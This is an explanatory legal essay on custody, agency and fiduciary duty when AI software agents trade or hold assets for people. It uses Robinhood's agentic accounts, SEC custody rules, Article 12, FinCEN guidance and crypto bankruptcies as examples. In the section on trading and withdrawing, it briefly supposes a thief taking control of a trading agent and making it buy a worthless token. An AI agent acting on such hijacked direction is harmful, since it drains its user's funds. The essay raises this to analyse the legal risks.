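# Custody and fiduciary duty when software agents hold assets for people

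## How software comes to hold or move a person's money

A software agent is a program that takes actions for a user, such as looking up a price, filling in a checkout page, or sending an order to a stockbroker. Today it usually runs on a large language model. In May 2026 the US brokerage app Robinhood opened customer accounts to such programs. The law that applies when the software loses somebody's money is much older, and courts and legislatures developed almost all of it with people and companies in mind. Custody law covers people who hold another person's assets or have authority to obtain possession of them. Agency law determines when one person's act counts as another's. Fiduciary law requires certain people to act for another's benefit and not for personal gain.

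Suppose Ana has $10,000 and wants to grow it without watching it every day. She can use software in four ways. She can open a connected account, an account in her own name at a bank or broker that a software agent may operate. She can open a managed account, where a firm invests the money at its own discretion and uses software to decide how. She can put the money in an agent wallet, a crypto wallet from which a software agent can sign transactions. Or her software agent can place the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases assets by fixed rules. These arrangements differ in where the money is held, who can move it and who triggers each transfer, though they may look nearly the same on a phone screen.

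### Owning, holding and acting for someone

Legal title is ownership recognized by law. The person with title can sell the thing and can usually demand it back from a stranger who took it. Possession means having the thing in one's hands or keeping. Control is the practical power to move or use it. A friend who borrows Ana's car has possession and control but not title. When the asset is an entry in a broker's records, there is nothing to hold, so possession matters less. A program can have the power to move such an asset without owning anything, which makes control more important.

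In an agency relationship, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent in law, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent in law agrees to do so. If the agent in law buys shares within the authority the principal gave, the purchase binds the principal as if she had made it herself. In a trust, by contrast, legal title to the property passes to the trustee, who must use it for someone else, the beneficiary. The trustee's own creditors normally cannot reach the property. A trustee also does not have to follow the beneficiary's orders the way an agent in law must follow the principal's.

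Trustees and legal agents are fiduciaries. A fiduciary owes a duty of loyalty, which forbids unauthorised conflicts of interest and unauthorised profits, and normally a duty of care, which requires the skill and diligence of a prudent person in the same position. Most people who do business with Ana owe her neither duty. A car dealer, for example, may steer her toward the model with the highest profit margin, as long as he does not deceive her.

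OpenClaw is an open-source software agent that starts on a timer and works through its user's goals, often while the user sleeps. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, lists three essentials of agency (a delegated goal, freedom over the method, and consequences that flow back to the person who gave the authority) and finds all of them in OpenClaw. This shows that OpenClaw behaves like an agent in law, but legal agency also requires an agreement between two persons, and Ma concedes that the software has no legal personality, holds no title and cannot be a defendant in court. Ma also calls the trustee a special class of agent, which blurs the difference between trustees and agents over title.

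### The connected account

Robinhood is the main real case. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could link outside software agents to its trading system through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI program operate other applications. Ana would use a desktop computer to connect an AI product she already uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and log in to Robinhood to authorise it. She would then open a dedicated "agentic" account, which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* classes as a self-directed individual account, and move her $10,000 into it. Next she would type an instruction, such as one of Robinhood's samples, which is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops by 2% or more in a day. The agent would then fetch quotes and send orders, which Robinhood would execute. The money stays with Robinhood throughout, and the maker of the AI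 product never holds any of it. Robinhood's brokerage company provides the account, and an affiliated company clears the trades.

The software agent can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all Ana's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated one. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed commands for viewing accounts, getting quotes, and simulating, placing and cancelling orders. It listed none for withdrawing cash, though Robinhood did not present the list as complete. If there was no such command, the agent could lose all of Ana's $10,000 through bad trades but could not send it to a stranger, and that difference bears on the legal test of custody.

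Whether Ana approved the trade herself depends on a setting. At the May launch, Robinhood promised order previews "when appropriate", but a customer could tell the software agent to trade without asking for confirmation. In the version Robinhood built into its own app in September, trade approval is on unless the customer turns it off. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* gives the fullest description of what happens when approval is off, but the company wrote it for employees who tested the product before release, so the customer terms may differ. Under that agreement, the software agent then submits trades without further review. A tester can also set up automations that run as often as every minute and keep trading until the tester pauses or deletes them. Pausing stops only new instructions, and orders Robinhood has already received still bind the tester. On those terms, the last thing Ana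 did herself might have been to turn off approval, weeks before the trade that hurt her.

Robinhood launched a spending version on the same day. The software agent gets a virtual credit card number and checks out by itself. Under the settings in Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, Ana either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. The card draws on a lender's credit, not her savings, so a bad purchase leaves her with a debt.

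Robinhood told customers that they bear the losses: "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". It added that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the outside agents, and it treats every investment decision as the customer's own. In the same announcement, Robinhood promised that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the software did, and help resolve the dispute. These statements are compatible because reading a log after a complaint is not supervision. But if the promise is accurate, Robinhood may hold the best evidence of whether the software followed Ana's instruction.

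Lawyers at Husch Blackwell argued on LexBlog in July 2026 that such terms leave the harder regulatory questions open, and that after a loss the developer, the platform and the user may all dispute who is responsible. That seems right, because a contract between Ana and Robinhood can divide a loss between them but does not bind the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of securities markets.

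### Robinhood becomes the provider

On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which run inside the app and need no outside product. The customer names the agent, funds the dedicated account and picks a model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, describes a demonstration that offered two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In May, Ana had to bring her own provider, the firm that offers a software agent to users. Now Robinhood is the provider, and OpenAI or Anthropic is the model developer, the firm that trained the model the agent runs on.

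Robinhood has not settled on one description of this. At the end of October, its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still carried the May wording about a "third-party AI agent" that Robinhood does not control or supervise. In the employee agreement, the company had called the in-app agent a "first-party experience" and acknowledged that Robinhood operates the tools and the interface around the model. The two descriptions seem incompatible if they refer to the same product, but the old wording may be a leftover, or may apply only to the outside agents that customers can still connect. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents does not amount to giving financial advice.

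Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood said only that the product was "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". Far fewer customers actually use it. They had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had one, or about one in 200. On the October earnings call, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, put the assets in these accounts at over $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is around $1,700 per customer, or less if the number of customers grew in October, so Ana's $10,000 would be a large account.

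Roberts also described agents as "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. According to Robinhood's own release, agents "use Robinhood's tools" that often, and a use can be just a price lookup. That is about 200 uses per customer per day, and very likely only a small share are trades. In July a Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms whose users can connect their own agents.

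### The managed account

Robinhood Asset Management, another company in the Robinhood group, is an SEC-registered investment adviser that manages portfolios for customers. By late April the group's automated investing service, which charges a small percentage fee, had more than 285,000 customers and $1.6 billion in assets, according to The Information. That is over six times the amount Tenev gave for the agentic accounts half a year later.

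In an account of this kind, Ana typically answers questions about her goals and her tolerance for loss, signs a contract that gives the firm discretion, and transfers her $10,000. The shares and cash normally sit in an account in her name at a broker or bank, where the adviser has authority to trade. The adviser's software picks the investments and rebalances them as prices move, and Ana doesn't approve any trades after she signs. Each trade is the adviser's decision, even if no employee looks at the order, because the firm agreed to make the decisions and chose to use software to do it.

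A program also picks the shares while Ana is asleep if she uses a connected account with approvals switched off. The managed account comes with a registered firm that has promised to exercise judgment for her, but under the terms of the connected account, that judgment is hers.

### The agent wallet

With crypto, Ana doesn't need a broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it records assets under addresses rather than names.

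A private key is the secret number that authorises transfers from a crypto wallet. On Bitcoin and Ethereum it is a whole number *k* of up to 256 bits. Wallet software multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k* to get a public key, *K* = *kG*, and derives the wallet's address from *K*. Computing *K* from *k* takes a fraction of a second, but the scheme is secure only if nobody can, in practice, compute *k* from *K*. To move assets, the software combines *k* with the details of the transfer to compute a signature. The network's computers check the signature against *K* without receiving *k*. They do not check who produced the signature, so it works equally well whether it comes from Ana, her software agent or a thief who copied the key. No bank can reverse the transfer, though the issuers of some tokens can freeze them. If Ana loses the only copy of the key, nobody can move the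 assets again.

Suppose Ana buys $10,000 of a stablecoin, a token meant to keep the value of a dollar, and sends it to a wallet that her software agent can use. The tokens are recorded on a ledger at the wallet's address, and moving them requires a signature made with the wallet's private key. Who can move them therefore depends on where the key is kept. If it is in a file on the agent's computer, then Ana, the agent, and anyone who breaks into the computer can move all the tokens. If the wallet provider keeps the key on its servers and signs at the agent's request, the provider may be able to move the tokens too, unless it has designed the system to prevent that. It can also refuse to sign transfers above a limit that Ana sets. Some systems split the signing power so that no party can sign alone. Unless Ana has chosen to approve each signature herself, the agent authorizes it.

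### The smart contract

The software agent then sends Ana's tokens to a lending pool, a smart contract that takes in tokens from many people, lends them to borrowers who put up collateral, and credits interest by a formula. The tokens sit at the pool's own address, for which nobody has a private key. They leave only when someone sends a transaction that meets the conditions in the code. The network's computers then run the code and update the ledger. A borrower with enough collateral can take tokens out, and Ana's software agent can withdraw her share as long as borrowers have not taken out too much of the pool.

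In many such contracts, a few people also hold an administrator key that lets them pause or replace the program. They may be able to move everyone's money, or at least decide whether anyone else can. Without such a key, the code runs as its developers wrote it, including any mistakes, and a stranger may be able to empty the pool with a transaction that meets every condition in the code.

### Three questions

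Suppose Ana finds one morning that $4,000 of her $10,000 is gone. Her case raises three legal questions, in this order.

Who holds the assets determines whether the remaining $6,000 is Ana's property or only a claim against a firm. The difference matters most if the firm fails.

Attribution is the legal term for treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person. If the trade is attributed to Ana, it generally binds her, and the other party keeps what they received.

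A trade can bind Ana to the buyer even if the adviser who placed it breached a duty to her. In that case, the adviser may have to compensate her for the loss.

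## Custody: who holds the assets when software can move them

US law has no single test for who holds Ana's $10,000. Investment advisers, brokers and money transmitters are each subject to a different test, and state commercial law has another, which mainly protects people who buy digital assets or lend against them. The tests rarely conflict over shares at a broker, but they do conflict over a crypto wallet when both Ana and a program can sign transactions.

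### The SEC custody rule

The SEC adopted its custody rule for investment advisers in 1962 to protect clients from theft, misuse and an adviser's insolvency, according to *Safekeeping of Client Assets* (2023). The rule, 17 CFR 275.206(4)-2, applies only to advisers that have registered with the SEC or should have. An adviser has custody if it holds client funds or securities, directly or indirectly, or has "any authority to obtain possession" of them.

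An adviser has custody if it keeps client cash in its own bank account, or if an affiliate holds client assets in connection with the adviser's advice. For example, if customers of Robinhood Asset Management keep their shares at Robinhood's brokerage company, the adviser has custody even though it doesn't hold the shares itself.

An adviser can also have custody without holding any assets. The rule's examples include having a power of attorney to withdraw a client's money by instructing the bank, and serving as trustee of a client's trust. An adviser that deducts its own fee from a client's account also has custody, though the rule imposes fewer requirements on it. SEC staff have applied the same reasoning to passwords, so an adviser with a client's login has custody if the login lets the adviser withdraw money or send it to somebody else's account, even if the adviser has never done so.

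If Ana gives her ordinary brokerage password to an adviser's software agent, the adviser very likely has custody. If the agent instead connects through a system with no withdrawal command, which Robinhood's appears to be, the adviser very likely does not. If the provider is neither registered as an adviser nor required to be, the custody rule does not apply to it, no matter how much it can withdraw.

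### Trading and withdrawing

The SEC explained in 2003 why an adviser's authority to trade a client's shares is not authority to obtain possession of them, even though a literal reading might suggest it is. Custodians generally work under instructions to release shares only when the cash arrives, and cash only when the shares arrive, an arrangement called delivery versus payment. When an adviser sells $1,000 of Ana's shares, they leave her account on the adviser's instruction, but she receives cash in return. When the adviser buys shares for her, she receives the shares in return for her cash. The adviser can therefore change what is in Ana's account but can't take the shares or the cash.

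With some assets, such as bank loans and stakes in private funds, the buyer may have to send the money first and wait days for the paperwork. An adviser that can tell the custodian to pay for such an asset may also be able to tell it to pay the wrong person. SEC staff asked the industry about these assets in 2019, but the inquiry did not lead to a rule.

Delivery versus payment also doesn't prevent trades at bad prices. Suppose a thief who owns a thinly traded stock gets control of Ana's software agent. The thief can make the agent buy the stock at ten times its value, and the cash and shares will still change hands correctly. This is hard to do on a stock exchange, because the thief can't be sure Ana's agent will be the buyer, and the broker may notice and freeze the account. It is much easier on a blockchain, where anyone can create a worthless token in minutes and open a trading pool for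 it. An agent that can only swap tokens can then swap all of Ana's $10,000 for the worthless token, in a single transaction that either completes on both sides or fails on both. An agent's power to trade is therefore close to the power to withdraw, unless the wallet restricts which tokens the agent may buy and at what price.

In February 2023 the SEC proposed replacing the custody rule for investment advisers with a "safeguarding rule" (Federal Register, March 2023). Discretionary authority to trade a client's assets would have counted as custody, and the rule would have covered all client assets, including rare coins and real estate, instead of only "funds or securities" (Carlton Fields, *SEC Proposes to Remake Advisers Act Custody Rule for a Modern World*). An adviser whose only power was to order trades that settle by delivery versus payment could have skipped the surprise examination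 if a qualified custodian held the assets (Katten, *SEC Proposes Amendments to the Custody Rule*).

The SEC withdrew the safeguarding rule in June 2025 without ever adopting it, though some websites describe it as adopted. The Defiant's *SEC Crypto Custody Rewrite Enters White House Review* (2026) treats the custody proposal that followed as a separate project. The SEC issued that proposal on October 1, 2026, and it takes the opposite approach to discretionary trading. According to Shaw (2026), in *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading*, it aims to let advisers trade at their discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements.

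### What an adviser with custody must do

An adviser with custody must normally keep the assets with a qualified custodian. Qualified custodians include banks, savings associations with federal deposit insurance, registered brokers, futures brokers and some foreign institutions. The custodian keeps the assets either in a separate account under the client's name or in an account under the adviser's name, as agent or trustee, that contains only client assets. The adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the custodian sends each client a statement at least once a quarter.

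Advisers with custody must also undergo a surprise examination once a year, in which an independent accountant chooses a date without warning the adviser and verifies that the assets exist. If the accountant finds a material discrepancy, the accountant must notify the SEC within one business day. Advisers who have custody only because they deduct fees from client accounts are exempt, and funds can satisfy the requirement by sending audited accounts to their investors. If the adviser or its affiliate is the custodian, an outside accountant must also report on the custodian's internal controls.

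Bernard Madoff's fraud helps explain these requirements. He held his clients' assets at his own firm and mailed them invented statements until 2008. A statement from an honest custodian would have shown them that the shares did not exist. In 2009 the SEC stopped letting advisers send the statements themselves.

Crypto fits the rule badly. An accountant can look up the balance at an address and ask the custodian to sign a message proving that it has the key, but cannot prove that nobody else has a copy. *Crypto Asset Custody by Investment Advisers After the SEC's Proposed Safeguarding Rule* (2023) found another problem, which is that few qualified custodians existed for crypto. The article carries a disclaimer on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a large crypto investor, but the SEC has since accepted much the same point.

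It is unclear how much crypto the rule covers. *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), a submission to the SEC, argues that the rule does not apply to a crypto asset that is neither a security nor "funds". That follows from the rule's text, but Katten reported that the SEC implied in 2023 that most crypto assets probably were one or the other. Under the GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal statute due to take effect by January 2027, stablecoins from permitted issuers are not securities. The rule would then cover Ana's stablecoin, for example, only if it counts as funds. That seems plausible because people use stablecoins as dollars, but the SEC has not settled the question.

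### State trust companies

Many firms that specialise in holding crypto are state-chartered trust companies. Advisers were unsure whether these companies met the definition of a bank, which depends partly on how much of a trust company's business is taking deposits or exercising fiduciary powers.

On September 30, 2025, SEC staff said in a no-action letter that they would not recommend enforcement against advisers and regulated funds for treating a qualifying state trust company as a bank for holding crypto and related cash. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists the conditions: the adviser must inquire into the company every year, review its audited accounts and internal control reports, disclose the risks to clients, and conclude that the arrangement is in their best interest. The company must keep client assets separate from its own and faces limits on pledging them for its own borrowing.

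The letter enlarged the supply of custodians without changing the rule. Later staff could withdraw it, and it does not bind a court.

### Brokers: possession or control

The money in Ana's connected account at Robinhood is subject to a different rule. Crenshaw (2025), then an SEC commissioner, reminded a crypto roundtable that brokers have their own custody rules. The main one, Rule 15c3-3, requires a broker to promptly obtain, and then keep, "physical possession or control" of every security that a customer has fully paid for. If the customer has borrowed from the broker to buy shares, the broker must do the same for any shares beyond those worth 140% of the debt. Control means keeping the securities in an approved place, such as a central depository or a bank that has no claim on them. The broker must also put cash it owes to customers, in an amount set by a formula, into a reserve account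 for their exclusive benefit.

The adviser rule is meant to catch people who might take a client's assets, while Rule 15c3-3 is meant to ensure that a broker has its customers' assets and is not using them to finance its own business. Limited control over the assets can therefore be enough to give an adviser custody, but in a broker's case it may be a violation of Rule 15c3-3. Rule 15c3-3 applies in the same way whether Ana or her software agent typed the order, because the broker has the shares in both cases.

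For years brokers could not tell what counted as possessing a token. In 2019 staff of the SEC and of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, doubted that holding a private key was enough, because somebody else might have a copy. In May 2025 SEC staff said that the possession-or-control requirement does not cover crypto assets that are not securities. On December 17, 2025, they said they will not object if a broker treats itself as having physical possession of a crypto security, provided that it can transfer the token on the blockchain, has assessed the blockchain's weaknesses, and has planned for events such as an attack or a split in the ledger. The broker must also protect the keys so that nobody else, including the customer, can transfer the token without its authorization.

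That last condition has a large effect on agent wallets. If Ana has her own working key, the broker fails it.

Crenshaw also raised the problem that some of the largest crypto platforms had not registered with the SEC. These platforms act as both broker and exchange and require customers to move tokens into the platform's own wallet before trading. Rule 15c3-3 does not protect those customers.

### Control under Article 12

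The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that states enact as their own law. Most have now adopted Article 12, which covers digital assets that a person can control, and Ana's tokens should qualify. A person has control if the system gives her three things:

- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset;
- the exclusive power to stop others from enjoying it and to transfer control to someone else;
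- a way to identify herself as having those powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

Control depends on what someone has the power to do with an asset, so even a thief can have it. A buyer who gets control, gives value, acts in good faith and has no notice of a competing claim takes the asset free of that claim. If a thief sells Ana's tokens to such a buyer, she cannot recover them from the buyer.

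"Exclusive" has an unusual meaning in Article 12. Ana's power can be exclusive even if she shares it with someone else or the program limits how she can use it. But it is not exclusive if she needs another person's cooperation to act and that person doesn't need hers. Ana can also have control through a provider, if the provider has control and acknowledges that it does so on her behalf.

### FinCEN's test

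The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces rules against money laundering, requires money transmitters to register with it, run a compliance program and report suspicious transactions. Under its 2019 guidance, whether a wallet provider is a money transmitter depends on who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A company that keeps customers' keys and moves tokens for them is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software for people to hold their own keys is not.

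FinCEN also addressed wallets that need more than one key. It treats a provider as a money transmitter if the provider can move the value by itself, regardless of what the contract calls it, but not if the provider only adds a second signature to the owner's.

### Ana's agent wallet under the four tests

Suppose the provider runs Ana's software agent on its own servers. If she instead ran an open-source agent on her own computer and no company could reach it, only Ana would have any authority.

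A person who uses a software agent to manage her assets could set up the key that signs transactions in four ways. She could keep it herself and sign whatever the agent suggests, or let the provider keep it. She could split it into three shares, held by her, the provider and an independent recovery company, with any two able to sign. Or she could keep a full key and give the agent another that can send up to $500 a day.

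The table compares the tests as if each rule applied to this provider and these tokens. It treats the provider as a registered adviser under the SEC custody rule, as a broker under Rule 15c3-3, and as neither under FinCEN's test, because firms that the SEC registers and supervises are generally not money transmitters.

| Who can sign | SEC custody rule: does the provider have custody? | Rule 15c3-3: does the provider have possession? | Article 12: who has control? | FinCEN: is the provider a money transmitter? |
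|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | No | No | Ana | No |
| The provider alone | Yes | Yes, if it meets the staff's conditions | The provider, and Ana too if it acknowledges holding for her | Yes |
| Any two of Ana, the provider and the recovery company | Unclear | No | Arguably all three, arguably nobody | Probably not |
| Ana without limit, the agent up to $500 a day | Yes | No | Ana | Probably not |

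The tests agree when one person has the only key, and come apart when two people have some power.

If the agent's provider is an adviser, it has custody despite the $500 daily limit, because the rule covers "any authority" to obtain possession and has no minimum amount. At $500 a day, the agent could empty the wallet in 20 days. The provider is probably not a money transmitter, because it lacks total control, but FinCEN's guidance does not address spending limits, and a regulator could argue that the provider's control over each day's $500 is complete. A broker would fail the possession test because Ana can move the tokens without it. Under Article 12, Ana keeps control because she can act alone and the agent cannot stop her.

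With the split key, whether the provider has custody depends largely on the recovery company. If the company signs whatever the provider asks it to, the two of them can take all the assets, and the provider has custody in substance. If the company is independent, the provider shares a power that it cannot use without someone else's consent. "Any authority" is broad enough to cover a shared power, but a provider that needs consent each time arguably has no authority to *obtain* anything.

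Article 12 is no clearer here. On one reading, all three parties have control. Ana needs a co-signer but not any particular one, so neither the provider nor the recovery company fits the exception for lopsided sharing. But if the provider and the recovery company together count as "the other person", Ana loses control, because they can act without her and she cannot act without one of them. The same argument applies to each of the others, so on this reading nobody has control. The first reading seems better, because a rule under which nobody controls an ordinary shared wallet would be of little use to buyers and lenders. Ana could avoid the doubt by having a co-signer acknowledge in writing that any control it has is on her behalf.

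### The October 2026 proposal

The SEC's new proposal would resolve the split-key question against the provider, at least if the provider is an adviser. It would permit "adviser self-custody" of crypto in limited circumstances. Crypto users normally take "self-custody" to mean that the owner holds the keys, but *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports that Commissioner Hester Peirce clarified that here it means the adviser acts as custodian.

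Bureaucracy Times' *Self-Custody, Provided It Isn't Yours* (2026) is an opinion piece by an editor who owns bitcoin, but it cites the SEC's release section by section and credits the agency where it agrees. An adviser that holds even part of a key would be in self-custody. It would have to determine in writing, at the start and then every quarter, that no qualified custodian is available. It would also have to keep each client's tokens at an address used only for that client and have two people authorize every transaction. If "people" means human beings, the two-person requirement would prevent an adviser in self-custody from letting a software agent sign on its own.

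The adviser also could not share key material with anyone outside the firm, including the client. Ana's arrangement with three shares would count as custody, and this restriction would prevent an adviser from offering it under this route. The SEC considered an alternative in which every transfer would require the client's share, but that share alone would not be sufficient. It acknowledged that this would reduce the risk of unauthorized transfers by the adviser, but objected that clients might lose their share, and the assets with it, that they might not store it securely, and that waiting for their approval could make an adviser miss trades.

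Bureaucracy Times argues that delay hurts the adviser's strategy but does not endanger the client's coins. That is right about safety, but the client is paying for the strategy, and an agent that trades every few minutes would be useless if Ana had to approve each trade. The SEC's objection is weak for a client who trades once a month. A rule could let the client choose.

Adviser self-custody is unlikely to reach customers like Ana soon. The SEC estimated its cost at about $434,000 per adviser per year, according to Bureaucracy Times. An adviser that charges 1% would need over $43 million of clients' crypto in self-custody to cover that. The SEC estimated the proposal's total cost over ten years at $4.06 billion, using a 3% discount rate, and its measurable benefits at about $1.5 million. This comparison makes the proposal look worse than it is, because the SEC could not quantify the main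 benefit, access to crypto through advisers and funds.

The proposal would also let state trust companies serve as custodians, which would make the no-action letter's policy a rule. Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC proposes amendments for custody of cryptoassets rules* quotes SEC Chairman Paul Atkins as saying the proposal would create a compliant pathway "where none existed before". The SEC set a comment period of about 60 days from publication in the Federal Register. Until it adopts a final rule, the existing custody rule and the staff positions remain in place.

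### Could a vault be a custodian?

Some in the crypto industry want to do without an institutional custodian. The *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* asks the SEC to accept ways of safeguarding crypto without a qualified custodian, and describes them as sound practice whether or not the custody rule applies. One candidate is an on-chain vault, a smart contract that holds clients' tokens and lets a manager move them only as its code permits.

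A vault can separate trading from withdrawing more strictly than a contract with a bank can. Its code might let the manager's key move tokens only among five named lending pools, and might send withdrawals only to the address from which the client deposited. A dishonest manager could not then transfer the tokens to his own address, whereas an ordinary custodian might be deceived by a forged instruction. Anybody can also check the vault's balance at any time, while the surprise examination happens once a year. A vault can hold a new token on the day it appears, when banks may still be many months from supporting it.

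The argument against calling a vault the custodian is that a qualified custodian is an institution with supervisors and capital that a client can sue, and a vault has none of this. A public balance shows that the tokens exist, but not who has the keys or whether the manager has promised the same tokens to two people. Errors in the code are also a risk, as with any smart contract. Anyone with an administrator key that can replace the code can probably obtain possession of all the assets, and calling the vault the custodian would hide this.

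A vault may be more useful as evidence about whether the manager has custody. If the code really prevents the manager from withdrawing the tokens or swapping them for worthless ones, the manager arguably has no authority to obtain possession of them, and so does not have custody under the SEC rule. This argument doesn't depend on treating the code as a bank. But it leaves Ana without a custodian and, if nobody can change the code, perhaps without anyone accountable for it.

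## Trust or debt: what a person gets back when the holder fails

If a firm holding client assets goes bankrupt, who owns those assets depends mostly on property and contract law, and one clause in the terms of use can settle it. The SEC's custody rule requires advisers to keep client assets safe, but it does not determine who owns them in a bankruptcy.

### Trust, bailment and debt

If Ana leaves a gold bar with a vault company, the arrangement is usually a bailment. The company holds the bar, but she still owns it and can demand that same bar back, even if the company is bankrupt. If she deposits $10,000 in a bank, the bank owns the money and owes her a debt of $10,000. She is safe mainly because the government insures the deposit. A trustee also has legal title, but its own creditors normally cannot take the trust property.

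Bailment suits physical things. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* that English law traditionally divides personal property into "things in possession", which people can touch, and "things in action", which are rights such as debts. Nobody can physically hand over a token as Ana hands over a gold bar, so disputes about crypto are nearly always about whether there is a trust or a debt.

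When a US firm files for bankruptcy, its property becomes an estate used to pay creditors. Property the firm holds on trust stays out of the estate, apart from the bare legal title. An unsecured creditor has no claim to any particular asset and shares what remains after secured lenders and certain priority claims are paid.

### What Ana's $10,000 is worth

Suppose the provider of Ana's agent wallet holds the only key to her $10,000 of stablecoins, and then fails. It has $60 million in assets, including all $40 million of its users' tokens. It owes $100 million, of which $40 million is due to users and $60 million to unsecured lenders and suppliers. This example excludes bankruptcy costs.

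If the provider held the tokens on trust, the users take their $40 million and Ana gets her full $10,000. The lenders and suppliers share the other $20 million and get 33 cents on the dollar. If the provider only owed the users a debt, everyone shares the $60 million and gets 60 cents on the dollar, so Ana gets $6,000.

Now suppose thieves had already taken a quarter of the users' tokens. The trust pool contains $30 million instead of $40 million, and the provider has $30 million of its own. The users share the pool in proportion to their balances:

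$10,000 × 30/40 = $7,500.

If the provider is liable for the theft, Ana also has an unsecured claim for the missing $2,500. Such claims from users total $10 million, bringing all unsecured claims to $70 million against $30 million of assets. She would get about 43% of her $2,500, or $1,071, for a total of $8,571.

A trust makes no difference if the provider's entire $100 million debt is to users and it has only $60 million of their tokens. Ana, who is owed $10,000, gets $6,000 either way. The trust protects her from the provider's other creditors, but not from a shortage shared by all users.

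Whether assets are held in trust or owed as a debt can also matter if prices change. A trust beneficiary may get the tokens themselves back, while a creditor's claim is often for a fixed number of dollars. In the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX, customers' claims were for the dollar value of their holdings on November 11, 2022, as the law firm Croke Fairchild explains in *CLARITY in Bankruptcy* (2026). If Ana had $10,000 of bitcoin on that date and its price doubled during the case, her claim would still be for $10,000.

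### Cryptopia: a trust without much paperwork

In January 2019 hackers stole about NZ$30 million of crypto from Cryptopia, a New Zealand exchange. This was between 9% and 14% of the crypto it held. Its shareholders put it into liquidation that May, and the liquidators estimated that about NZ$170 million of crypto remained. More than 800,000 account holders claimed the remaining crypto as their property, while about 37 creditors wanted it shared among everyone the company owed.

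In *Ruscoe v Cryptopia Ltd (in liquidation)* (Gendall, 2020), the New Zealand High Court held that the crypto was property and that Cryptopia held it on express trusts for the account holders. An express trust requires certainty about the intention to create it, the property it covers, and who benefits. Cryptopia's database listed each user's balance, which was enough to identify the property and the beneficiaries, even though the coins were in pooled wallets and the balances kept changing.

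Cryptopia's intention to create a trust was harder to show, because its terms did not mention one until August 2018 and about 537,000 account holders did not use the exchange after that. Gendall held that a trust had existed for each type of coin since Cryptopia first accepted it, and that the new terms only confirmed this.

One reason Gendall gave for finding a trust was that Cryptopia kept the private keys and did not give them to users. That seems weak, because a company that owned the coins would do the same. The company's accounts are better evidence, because they listed only Cryptopia's own coins as assets and showed no debt to users for the rest. Cryptopia also did not trade users' coins for its own benefit, and it told users on its website that they were depositing and trading their own crypto. Gendall distinguished Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2*, in which the court had found no trust,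 partly because that exchange traded heavily on its own platform and lent out crypto.

Each type of coin had its own trust, so a theft of one type reduced only the shares of people who held that type when the theft happened.

### Celsius: "all right and title"

Celsius was a US crypto lender that paid customers "rewards" on crypto they deposited in its Earn accounts. When it filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, it had about 600,000 of these accounts, holding crypto worth roughly $4.2 billion. On January 4, 2023, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York held in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order Regarding Ownership of Earn Account Assets* that the crypto belonged to Celsius and the customers were unsecured creditors.

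The court based its decision on the terms of use, in which customers granted Celsius "all right and title to such Eligible Digital Assets, including ownership rights". The same clause allowed Celsius to lend, pledge or sell the crypto without keeping an equal amount in reserve. It also included a warning that customers might have only a creditor's rights if Celsius went bankrupt.

The customers replied that the terms repeatedly called the deposits loans, and that people still own what they lend. That is true of ordinary objects such as a lawnmower, but the court pointed out that people who lend shares to a broker commonly transfer title, and the broker must return equivalent shares. Even if the deposits were only loans, the customers would still be unsecured creditors.

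Some customers also relied on public statements by the chief executive, Alex Mashinsky. None of them put the statements into evidence at the hearing, and under New York law such statements cannot change the meaning of a clear contract. Customers had to click to accept the terms, and the court held that doing so bound them even if they had not read them. The court left claims of fraud and breach of contract for later.

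The ruling allowed Celsius to sell about $18 million of stablecoins to help pay for its bankruptcy. Even if the court had ruled that the customers owned their coins, they would not all have been repaid in full, because Celsius no longer had enough coins.

According to Croke Fairchild, customers with Custody accounts at Celsius kept their property because their terms preserved their ownership, though the court did not decide who owned the crypto in those accounts. Whether a Celsius customer was an owner or a creditor could therefore depend on the type of account, even for the same coins.

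### Shares at a failed broker

Ana's shares in a connected or managed account have stronger protection. Article 8 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers securities that people hold through a broker or bank. Under section 8-503, the securities needed to cover customers' holdings are not the broker's property, and the broker's creditors generally cannot claim them (New York State Senate, *Property Interest of Entitlement Holder in Financial Asset held by Securities Intermediary*, 2014).

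Shares a broker bought for itself can be used to meet its customers' claims. Suppose customers are entitled to 1,000 shares of a company, but the broker has only 900, including 200 it bought with its own money. All 900 go toward the customers' claims, and under section 8-503 each customer has an interest in 90% of the shares due to her, no matter when she bought them.

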